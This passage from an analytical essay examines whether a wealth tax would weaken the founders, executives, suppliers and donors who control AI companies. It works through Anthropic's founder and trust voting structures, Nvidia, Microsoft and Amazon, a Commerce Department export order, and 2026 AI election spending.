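The founders also have votes from their ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million Class A shares in October, or 1.68 billion in total. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* gives 13.22 billion shares of all kinds after the listing. Subtracting the known blocks of non-voting stock leaves roughly 9 billion Class A shares. The founders would have almost a fifth of those, which adds about 9 points to the 50.1% and gives them about 59% of the general vote.

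Those extra points could decide a vote only if the founders disagreed and Class F followed the Class A vote. A wealth tax could take them away, but that would usually not change the outcome.

### What the founders and employees can do together

Shareholders have been able to override the trust since before the listing. An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the terms, which left outsiders unable to tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. By late 2025 the terms were clearer. Overriding the trust required either 85% of the voting stock or 75% of the founders' shares together with half of the earliest investors' preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares.

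The new structure gives employees their own share class, Class E, which Popular AI describes as a vote on specified protections in the company's rules. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic excluded the founders from Class E, so they cannot provide that support themselves.

The employees' vote is a sensible check on the founders. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust to release a model faster, they would have to persuade the people who built and tested that model. Anthropic's employees could vote the change down without risking their jobs, whereas OpenAI's employees had no such vote in November 2023 and had to threaten a mass resignation to get their way.

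But employees also have a lot of money at stake. Bercea counts about 5,300 employees in September and about 4.9 billion shares that Anthropic had promised through options, stock awards and other commitments, on top of the shares already outstanding. If half of the promised shares belonged to current employees, the average would be about 460,000 shares each, worth $38 million at the offer price. A delay that reduced the share price by 10% would cost such an employee almost $4 million. The trustees have no comparable reason to object to a delay, so the founders and employees might want to overrule them.

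A wealth tax would hardly weaken the employees' financial motive, as at OpenAI, although many more of them than at OpenAI could be above Elizabeth Warren's $50 million threshold. Their Class E votes come from working at Anthropic, so they would presumably keep them after selling ordinary shares to pay the tax.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company thought this legal form was not enough. The form permits directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, because shareholders still elect them. A trust that can elect and remove directors lets people other than shareholders hold the directors to the company's purpose.

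Anthropic gives a different reason for the founders' share, saying it believes the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, reported in August that Amodei owned about 2% of the company. Without special votes, he and the other founders could have lost every general vote to outside investors. The trust would still have elected its directors, but investors could have chosen the other three directors and decided all other shareholder votes.

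A defender could add that the trust and the founders check each other. The founders cannot remove the directors the trust elects, and the trustees cannot take the founders' votes. The founders and employees could overrule the trustees if the trustees made a serious mistake. The trust's directors could try to stop the founders if they became reckless, unless the seat that requires extra approval had gone to someone who agreed with the founders.

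Investors had some chance to object. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' control. New investors bought the stock even though Anthropic had warned Class A shareholders that they generally could not affect a vote "regardless of how they vote". The company raised the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and still sold them above its planned price range of $70 to $78. The stock first traded at $111.50 but fell to $88.91 by the end of the second day.

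Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that may help explain this. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while single-class technology companies have trailed theirs by 2.4 points. The difference may reflect the quality of the companies rather than founder control, since founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

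The critics are more worried about who can enforce the trust agreement if something goes wrong. Sharma points out that ordinary shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep that much until the case ends. With roughly 9 billion Class A shares, that is about $75 billion of stock at the offer price. Nobody who first bought at the listing could qualify before November 2027. The company, the voting trustees and the holder of Class F can also enforce the agreement, but they include the people an outside shareholder might want to sue.

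Others doubt that the trustees are independent enough or suited to the job. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a law school programme on AI, called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or call the trustees' independence into question. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The backgrounds of its four members support that, since they know a great deal about health, security, economics and physics, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

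Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor, has made the opposite complaint about such arrangements, that the guardians may have too much freedom. His example was Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent board caused trouble for its owner, Unilever. Seven US states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total. Fried told Fortune (2026) that it was "an ill-considered arrangement", because the board members could damage Unilever as much as they liked and nobody could easily remove them. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors and have no term limits.

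The complaints that the trust is powerless and that it is too powerful could each be right, but at different times. The founders and employees can overrule the trust as long as they agree with each other. Once enough founders have left, nobody may be in a good position to correct the trustees, so Fried's objection matters more for Anthropic in twenty years than it does now.

### A 2% tax on $20 billion

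A founder's 240 million ordinary shares were worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. A 2% tax on them would cost $398 million in the first year, and Warren's higher rate above $1 billion would raise that to about $587 million. If the founder paid the 2% tax in shares, 4.8 million would go to the state or to new owners. Class F would still have 50.1% of the general votes, and the founder would still have one of the seven votes that decide how Class F votes.

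The founders might have trouble raising the cash at first, because their agreements with the banks prevent them from selling most of their shares until as late as November 2027. They sold 23.6 million shares in the listing, raising an average of about $280 million per founder. Before capital gains tax, that would have covered 70% of the first bill under a 2% wealth tax. Later bills would be easier to pay because the shares trade every day.

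According to Lichtenberg, founders keep their say over Class F even if they give away 98% of their shares. A founder who sold 2% of the remaining stake every year to pay a wealth tax would take about 194 years to sell that much. At 5% a year, it would take about 76 years. Capital gains tax at Californian rates would speed up the sales, but a founder paying the 2% wealth tax would still take about 120 years.

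Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, or 192 million shares each, worth about $112 billion for all seven at the offer price. A 2% tax would take 80 yearly payments to remove as much. The pledge would therefore disperse the founders' wealth much faster than the tax, but it also leaves their control in place.

| Shares left to each founder | Value at $83 | The seven founders' share of general votes |
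|---|---|---|
| 240 million, in October 2026 | $19.9 billion | about 59% |
| 196 million, after ten payments of 2% | $16.3 billion | about 58% |
| 48 million, after giving away 80% | $4.0 billion | about 52% |
| 4.8 million, after giving away 98% | $0.4 billion | about 50.3% |

The estimates in the last column assume the number of Class A shares stays at 9 billion. The founders cannot fall below 50.1% while Class F exists, however many shares Anthropic issues.

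Giving away the stock would reduce the tax. A founder with 48 million shares would owe about $80 million a year instead of $398 million, and would need another 114 years of 2% payments to reach the 98% point. If the stock went to a foundation the founder controlled, Saez and Zucman's rule for such foundations would keep the bill near $398 million, but the founder would still have the same say over Class F.

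Unlike the Fords, Anthropic's founders can give away voting shares without losing their majority, because it comes from a separate founders' voting share. A charity or tax office that received all seven founders' Class A stock could not outvote them.

The more the seven founders gave away or paid in tax, the wider the gap between their ownership and their control would become. At the 98% point, they would own about 0.25% of Anthropic and still have half of the general votes. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, that would make them more careless. But at an AI company, a smaller stake might also make caution easier, because a founder with $400 million of stock would lose far less from delaying a dangerous model than one with $20 billion. In either case, no one else would gain the power to insist on a delay.

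A 2% wealth tax would still achieve some of what its supporters want. The seven founders would pay about $2.8 billion a year on their Anthropic shares, leaving them less money for politics and other causes. But the dispersal argument fails here, because the votes that matter most do not depend on how many shares the founders own.

### Taxing the votes instead

Class F has no market price, because it has no economic rights and has never traded. An appraiser could estimate the value of the control it gives. If the estimate were 10% of a company worth $1.1 trillion, each founder's seventh would be worth about $16 billion, and a 2% tax on it would be about $310 million a year. Any such estimate would be easy to dispute, especially because Class F elects only a minority of the board.

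Legislators could avoid the appraisal with a rule like California's defeated one, which treated votes as ownership, but they would first have to decide what the whole company is worth. Bercea calculates about $1.10 trillion at the offer price counting only outstanding shares, and about $1.5 trillion counting promised shares too. The table also includes a round figure of $1.4 trillion and divides the 50.1% equally among the founders.

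| What the tax counts | Taxable value for each founder | One-time tax of 5% | Tax as a share of the founder's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares only | $19.9 billion | $1.0 billion | 5% |
| Votes, company worth $1.10 trillion | $79 billion | $3.9 billion | 20% |
| Votes, company worth $1.4 trillion | $100 billion | $5.0 billion | 25% |
| Votes, company worth $1.5 trillion | $107 billion | $5.4 billion | 27% |

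A founder who owed $5 billion could pay by selling about 60 million ordinary shares, or more to cover capital gains tax, and keep the same say over Class F. The rule would be hardest on the founders who had given away the most. One who had already given away 80% could not pay, because the bill would exceed the $4 billion of stock left.

A yearly tax on votes could end the founders' control. At 2%, each founder would owe about $2 billion a year on a seventh of their combined 50.1% of the votes. The bill would stay the same as the founder's stake shrank, so the 240 million shares would run out after about ten payments, or two if the founder had already fulfilled the pledge. A founder could avoid the tax by leaving Founder LLC, but each departure would divide the same 50.1% among fewer people and raise the bill for those who stayed. With three members left, each would owe about $4.7 billion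 a year, and if one more left, Class F would end after 90 days.

Supporters of dispersal want this outcome, and a tax on the value of the shares would not produce it in any founder's lifetime. But the main beneficiaries would be ordinary shareholders rather than the public. Ordinary shareholders would gain three seats on the board, and the trust would keep the right to elect the other four.

The equal split among seven founders could also be disputed. Amodei cannot direct Class F without three other founders, so he could argue that he controls none of its votes. A strict tax office could instead argue, by analogy with section 2036(b), that the founders act together and that each should count as having all 50.1%. Each founder would then owe about $35 billion (5% of about $700 billion), more than any of them has in Anthropic stock.

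The trust's votes are even harder to tax. The trust elects four of the seven directors. If a tax office treated those seats as a 57% stake in a $1.4 trillion company and divided it among the four sitting trustees, Bernanke and the other three would each owe $10 billion for a position that gives them no claim on the company's profits. They would resign, and nobody sensible would replace them. The state could bill the trust instead, but its Class T share pays no dividends. If the state billed Anthropic, the ordinary shareholders would bear a tax on power they do not hold.

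Adding the founders' votes to the trust's would also attribute 107% of Anthropic to people who are not its ordinary shareholders. Popular AI warns against adding the two figures because they describe different votes. A legislature would have to choose one measure of control and would probably leave out the trust, since its trustees have no fortune to tax. Founders of the next AI company could then put their voting share in a similar trust, choose the first trustees and owe no wealth tax on it.

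## Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon: power through executive office and the supply of compute

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use. Microsoft and Amazon rent out compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models. None of the three has super-voting shares or a shareholder with a majority of the votes. Their executives' power comes from jobs that a board can take away and from contracts that other AI companies depend on. A wealth tax would take shares from these executives, but they do not owe their positions to those shares.

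### Small stakes in very large companies

| Person | Position | Share of the votes | Shares taken by a first 2% payment | Share of the votes after ten payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | 3.58% | 16.2 million | 3.0% |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | 0.0066% | 9,700 | 0.0054% |
| Jeff Bezos | Executive chair, Amazon | 8.8% | 17.6 million | 7.3% |
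| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon | 0.022% | 46,000 | 0.018% |

The figures for stakes in Nvidia are from March (NVIDIA, 2026) and those for stakes in Amazon are from February (Amazon, 2026). Nadella directly owned 486,763 Microsoft shares after a sale in September (Williams, *Insider Selling*, 2026), and Microsoft had 7.43 billion shares outstanding (Microsoft, *Form 10-K*, 2026). The table assumes that the tax has no threshold, that each person pays all of it in shares, and that the companies neither issue nor cancel stock.

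Huang and Bezos also vote shares that a wealth tax might not count as theirs. Huang's 3.58% includes 58.7 million shares that belong to his family foundation, and Bezos's 8.8% includes 68.2 million that he can vote but not sell. The table counts these shares toward voting power but not toward the tax. Another 140 million of Huang's shares are in two irrevocable trusts of which he and his wife are trustees. A tax office might treat those as the beneficiaries' property, but the Huangs would still vote them.

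Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026) valued Bezos's stake at $255 billion in mid-May. At the same share price, the shares he can sell were worth about $237 billion, and a 2% annual tax on them would be $4.7 billion. Under the same tax, Jassy would owe about $12 million a year, and Huang would owe $1.6 billion a year for every $100 of Nvidia's share price.

Nadella would owe about $4.9 million at the price of his September sale, which is small compared with his latest yearly pay package of $90.6 million (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). In that sale he sold 86,525 shares, or 15% of those he directly owned. Eight yearly payments of a 2% tax would take about the same proportion. He remained chief executive after the sale, as he would after paying the tax.

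### What the votes are good for

Huang's shares could matter in a close vote. In June 2026 Nvidia's shareholders re-elected him as a director with 16.65 billion votes in favour, the most of the ten nominees, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board* (2026). His own shares made up about 5% of those votes, if he cast them all for himself.

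On another proposal at that meeting, the owners of about 69% of Nvidia's shares voted for or against. At that turnout, Huang would win a vote if 47.3% of the other votes went his way. After ten payments of the tax, he would need 47.8%. Bezos has a larger block, so at the same turnout he would need 42.7% of the other votes today and 44.1% after ten payments. The tax does reduce their influence, as its supporters say, but it would change the outcome only if the other shareholders' support fell between the two thresholds, a range of about 0.5 percentage points for Huang and 1.4 for Bezos.

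Huang might stay on Nvidia's board even if he lost a shareholder vote. If more votes go against a sitting director than for, the director must offer to resign, and the rest of the board has 90 days to decide whether to accept. Shareholders can demand a special meeting only if together they have owned at least 15% of the company for a year. BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest shareholders, together own 14.7%. The other directors, all of whom Nvidia classes as independent, are therefore best placed to remove a chief executive.

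Amazon offers the best reason to think a tax could affect who holds an office. Bezos stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and became executive chair. In 2026 a shareholder proposed that Amazon's chair be independent. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that the company benefits from Bezos's long-term focus, which it called "a result of his significant ownership stake". If the directors mean this, each tax payment would slightly weaken their reason for keeping him. After about 14 payments, BlackRock would have more votes than Bezos if its own holding stayed at its May level.

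But Bezos's stake has already shrunk much faster than the tax would shrink it. He owned 16% of Amazon in 2018, by the figure Kopczuk used, and the shares he can sell now come to 8.2%. A 2% annual tax would take 33 years to cut his stake that much. The decline had other causes, but an owner loses a share's vote whether he sells the share, gives it away or hands it to the state. Amazon's directors still cite his ownership as a reason for him to be chair.

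If a wealth tax led Bezos to sell shares, smaller shareholders would not necessarily gain the influence he lost. In 2026 Amazon kept seven shareholder proposals off the ballot. One asked for a report on how the company checks what customers do with certain products and services, which could matter a good deal for AI. Amazon said similar proposals had won too little support in earlier years. Berle and Means described this weakness of scattered ownership, and spreading Bezos's shares among more people could make it worse.

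### Eleven days without Huang

In November 2026 Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his personal conduct and left the board, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit* (2026). He kept his shares, so the episode is close to a natural experiment on the difference between holding office and owning stock. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Some of the reporting said that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. He disputes part of that account, and a committee of independent directors is still investigating.

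Nvidia's board did not at first intend to bring Jensen Huang back, as Holt (2026) noted in *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately*. It decided to reinstate him on November 22 and announced the decision the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026).

Assuming Huang sold no large block of shares in between, he could vote about 3.6% of Nvidia throughout, but for eleven days those votes gave him no authority over the company's chips, prices or customers. Kress, who held about 0.02% of the shares, had that authority, subject to the board. Huang regained it without buying any shares when the directors reinstated him. He could not have forced them to reinstate him, because his votes were far short of the 15% needed even to call a meeting.

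In a statement, NVIDIA said its directors had voted unanimously after meetings that satisfied them about Huang's candour and ability to lead. It said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had also made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. The directors set up a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

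It is harder to tell how much the government influenced the decision. NPR reported that President Donald Trump claimed credit for Huang's return. The board's statement describes only input from officials, and nobody has shown that they told the directors what to do. Still, the officials may have had something like a veto that they did not need to use. It is difficult to imagine the directors reinstating Huang if those officials had called him a risk, because Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in some countries and was already cooperating with government investigations.

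Market support was also among the reasons for the board's decision, according to International Business Times, and Nvidia's shares rose sharply after the announcement. If investors believe that a company is worth more under a particular person, its directors have a strong reason to keep that person. A wealth tax would count the higher share price, but more than 96% of the gain belongs to people other than Huang, so they would pay most of the tax on the value his reputation adds.

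His own fortune may have helped him in less visible ways. His foundation has donated $108.3 million of computing time to universities and other nonprofit researchers, which probably earned him some goodwill. In 2026 he also joined the president's council of advisers on science and technology. A tax would leave him less to give away. But neither the donations nor the appointment is evidence that his money influenced the directors, and Sam Altman returned to OpenAI even faster in 2023 with almost no stake in the company.

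### Suppliers with shares and no votes

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the November listing and Google held 13.4%, by Zinner's figures, which leave out the extra shares the banks sold. Amazon's stake was worth about $160 billion at the offer price and is entirely in non-voting Class N shares. The suppliers' other rights come from contracts.

Some of these contracts cover money that Anthropic has not yet received. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions. It then bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale alongside the listing, and the other $10 billion still depends on those conditions. The chipmaker AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. It bought half at the listing, and the rest depends on later milestones. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers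 Anthropic loans to help pay the rent on it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. The contracts also set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent.

Terms like these could give a supplier influence even without a seat on the board. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and has to order capacity long before it uses it. If its revenue fell short and it needed a loan, a later payment date or a waiver of some condition, the supplier could ask for something in return, such as a larger order, early access to a model or a promise not to buy from a competitor.

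Anthropic is in a fairly strong position to refuse now. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sales, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30. Even with no revenue, the new money would cover about 20 months of commitments at that rate. Anthropic also turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash by selling shares to Google and AMD. Its suppliers depend on it too. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing power, Amazon would lose a huge customer and damage its own $160 billion investment.

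Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. A 14.6% stake and a contract do not prove control. Amazon could still have influence without votes, and it might go unseen, since private negotiations about rent and delivery dates would rarely become public.

A personal wealth tax would barely affect this power. Bezos can sell 8.2% of Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so his indirect economic interest in Anthropic is about 1.2%. A 2% tax would reduce that to about 1.17% in the first year. Amazon would keep all its Anthropic shares and contracts, and Jassy would still manage them.

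Google is a partial exception, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at its parent, Alphabet. A tax that broke up their majority would eventually change who elects the directors responsible for Google's contracts with Anthropic. But Alphabet would still be the supplier, and its new directors would have the same commercial reasons to use whatever leverage it had.

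### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI shows how much a company can secure without appointing a director. Fortune reported that under the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that reach artificial general intelligence. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until an independent panel of experts confirms that a model has reached that milestone or until 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

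Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and its rights no longer cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. The end of exclusivity made it easier for OpenAI to find compute elsewhere, which weakens any threat by Microsoft to withhold it.

These rights depend little on the size of Microsoft's stake. New investors diluted the stake in March 2026, but that alone would not have shortened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. This access could affect OpenAI's safety decisions, because if its directors wanted to keep a powerful new system out of commercial use altogether, they would have to deal with Microsoft's contractual claim to the technology.

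In the one well-documented case of Microsoft using its position, its job offers in November 2023 helped make OpenAI employees' threat to resign credible. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it influenced who ran the company without having to cut off computing power or enforce a contract.

### How one letter withdrew two models

The US government changed an AI company's decision much more directly in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even its own staff. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which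 describes the letter, calls this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to both models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government had not published the order, so the public at first had only Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic said the order covered only people who were not US nationals. It probably disabled the models for everyone because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

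The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the standoff as ending in a fragile truce. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

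For 19 days, the people who normally decide whether to release a Claude model could not release these two, regardless of who owned Anthropic or elected its board. Very few officials had to agree to the order, and they did not need to own shares in the company. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the government's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

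Unlike the suppliers' contracts, this case shows an official using a right and the company changing course within hours. The government's dealings with OpenAI are less clear-cut. According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request can be refused, though a company that has just seen a competitor receive a binding order may treat it as something stronger.

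The order restricted what Anthropic could do, but it did not let Lutnick choose the company's directors, decide what its next model would be trained to do or run the models himself. The episode may reassure people who worry most about private power, but it may not reassure those who share Davidson and his colleagues' fear of a government-led coup. An official who can withdraw a model by letter could perhaps also decide who is allowed to keep it.

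### Taxing an office, a contract or a legal power

Legislators could try to include executive office in a wealth tax by assigning it a value. Suppose they valued Nadella's job at ten more years of his current pay, or $906 million before discounting. A 2% tax on that would cost him about $18 million a year. He could pay it out of his salary and stock awards, or ask Microsoft's board for a rise, which shareholders would fund. He would make the same decisions unless the tax was high enough to make him quit, in which case the board would give the same powers to someone else.

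Contracts and legal powers are even further from the reach of a tax on individuals. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology belong to the company, so a tax office would count them only as a tiny part of the value of each shareholder's Microsoft stock. The Commerce Department's authority over exports belongs to nobody and has no price. Lutnick is rich, but his authority as head of the department does not depend on his wealth.

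The tax would still collect a lot of money from Huang and Bezos, and over several decades it would make them less important as shareholders. To change sooner how these companies use their power, a government would have to act on that power directly. It could require an independent chair, as the shareholder at Amazon proposed, or forbid suppliers from attaching conditions about releases and competitors to their financing. It could also require its own orders to be published promptly and reviewed by a court within days.

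## The 2026 elections: company money and personal money in AI politics

A wealth tax could weaken the people who control AI companies, even if they kept control, by leaving them less money to spend on elections. Supporters have good reason to make this argument, because campaign money can affect the laws that bind every AI company, while a founder's shareholder votes control only one. Large personal donations also come out of the kind of fortune the tax reduces. How much the tax would matter depends on how much of the campaign money is personal and how much comes from the companies.

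Most of the AI industry's campaign money in 2026 went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but many are linked to nonprofit groups that do not have to.

### Who paid for the AI groups

Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's super PACs, wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override stricter state ones. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows that it raised $50.3 million by the end of 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million through its management company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

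Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, who founded the investment firm, gave another $25 million in February 2026. The donors listed in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks political money, gave about $75.9 million to the super PAC and its affiliates. The page's total is $80.8 million, but it seems to count a $5 million transfer between committees twice.

Sources differ on whether the Andreessen Horowitz money was personal. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts all $50 million as corporate, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* counts it as individual donations. The super PAC's filing partly supports both, since it records the first $25 million as one payment from the firm, then attributes half to each founder because the firm is a partnership.

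Meta funded its groups with company money. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) describes two efforts to counter state AI bills. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California committee.

Public First, a rival network, favours stronger regulation. Anthropic gave its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February and again in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. But if the nonprofit uses Anthropic's money for its other work, it has more of its remaining funds available for campaigns.

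Before the second gift, the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). About $60 million of that must have come from donors other than Anthropic, and the nonprofit does not have to name them. The nonprofit also supplied about two-thirds of the $12.9 million in receipts that Citation Needed's *Public First* lists for the network's super PACs. Six Anthropic employees gave those super PACs another $3.15 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and $999,900 from a member of the technical staff.

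| Network | Company treasuries | Investment firm | Named individuals and small donors | Undisclosed donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $0.4 million | $50.0 million | $25.5 million | – | $75.9 million |
| Meta's groups | $65.0 million | – | – | – | $65.0 million |
| Public First | $40.0 million | – | $4.3 million | $60.0 million | $104.3 million |
| All three | $105.4 million | $50.0 million | $29.8 million | $60.0 million | $245.2 million |
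| Share of the total | 43% | 20% | 12% | 24% | |

Named individuals gave about an eighth of the money, or a third if the Andreessen Horowitz gifts count as personal. Their share is larger if the total includes only disclosed money that the groups could spend on elections, which leaves out Anthropic's $40 million and the undisclosed $60 million. Companies gave 45% of that smaller total, and Andreessen Horowitz and individuals together gave 55%.

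The disclosed part of the table totals $185 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a similar figure, over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. The true total is probably higher. Leading the Future said in April that its network had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), about $65 million more than its main super PAC had reported to the commission. The gap could come from unpaid pledges or from gifts to its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

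### The campaign against Proposition 40

Billionaires spent far more to defeat a tax on themselves. *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026) reports that opponents of Proposition 40, California's proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires, spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent. The opponents' spending was about one and a half times the total in the table. By late October, the fight accounted for nearly half of all spending on California ballot measures in that election, according to *Who are the billionaires behind the $304 million effort* (Poston, 2026).

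The most prominent donor was Sergey Brin, a founder of an AI company, who gave $102 million. If all of that counts toward the $378 million, he alone supplied 27% of it. Rogelberg also names Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel as donors, so the share from people with large AI holdings was higher.

How much of this was AI money depends on the definition. Brin and Page control the company that makes Gemini, but they became rich from Google's search and advertising business long before Gemini existed. A wealth tax would treat a dollar from AI the same way as a dollar from search and advertising.

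Brin's group, Building a Better California, also works on other issues. In *Billionaire Sergey Brin is building political infrastructure*, Hong (2026) expects the group to outlast the fight over the tax. Even if a later tax reduced Brin's giving, an organisation with experienced staff and a list of supporters could raise money from others.

### What the money bought

Spending totals don't measure how much influence donors gained. Leading the Future's network spent $37.3 million on 50 races. The most it spent supporting any one candidate was $5.2 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Graham lost, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed.

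The two networks also spent against each other. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York, and Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. Together, these sums were about two-fifths of the networks' primary spending. The networks' combined spending is large, but at least some of it must have cancelled out.

Wins can also overstate the groups' effect on elections. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that the largest network was spending mostly in safe seats. A candidate in a safe seat would usually have won without the money, though the new member of Congress may still be grateful for it.

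The totals could also understate the donors' influence. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which built up large funds and used them to reward allies and punish opponents. Such a fund can influence legislators without being spent, and if a legislator dropped an AI bill because of the unspent money, no filing would record it. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) reports that, as of June 12, 17 groups had raised more than $237 million and spent only about $54 million.

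Money is most likely to have mattered in the vote on Proposition 40, because it lost by less than six points. Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026), in *Tax the rich — sometimes*, note that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, but they may have found an income tax more familiar, and the governor opposed the wealth tax. Nobody knows how the vote would have gone if each side had spent $38 million.

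### A yearly tax and the largest gifts

Brin was worth about $270 billion in September, according to *A Google co-founder is spending $100 million to defeat California’s wealth tax* (Wright and Duffy, 2026). The $102 million he gave was 0.04% of that, equivalent to $38 for someone with $100,000. The next table compares his gift with two others. It counts only Mark Zuckerberg's and Amodei's stakes in their AI companies as their wealth, and treats Meta's $65 million as if Zuckerberg had paid it personally.

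| Donor | Gift | Fortune or stake | Gift as a share of it | One year's tax at 2% | One year's tax at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin | $102 million | $270 billion | 0.04% | $5.4 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Zuckerberg, if he had paid for Meta | $65 million | $215 billion | 0.03% | $4.3 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Amodei | $1 million | $19.9 billion | 0.005% | $0.4 billion | $1.0 billion |

A 2% tax would cost Brin 53 times as much as his gift, but he would still have about $265 billion and could give the same amount again. If he had to sell shares to pay the tax, the gift would add only 2% to the amount he had to raise.

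The tax might affect donors more if their wealth is harder to sell. By Public Citizen's count, the Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Donald Trump, for $50 million in all. A 2% tax would take $50 million a year from a couple with $2.5 billion, the value of 0.3% of OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the tax and political gifts would both draw on the cash its owners have. The same would be true of investors whose money is tied up in private companies. Paying the tax in shares would remove that pressure.

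The tax would have a larger effect over time if donors gave a fixed fraction of their fortunes. The table shows how large a gift like Brin's would be after ten yearly tax payments, first if his fortune did not otherwise change and then if it grew by 10% a year before tax, the rate Zucman gave for billionaires.

| Brin's gift after ten years | No tax | 2% tax | 5% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune otherwise constant | $102 million | $83 million | $61 million |
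| Fortune grows 10% a year before tax | $265 million | $216 million | $158 million |

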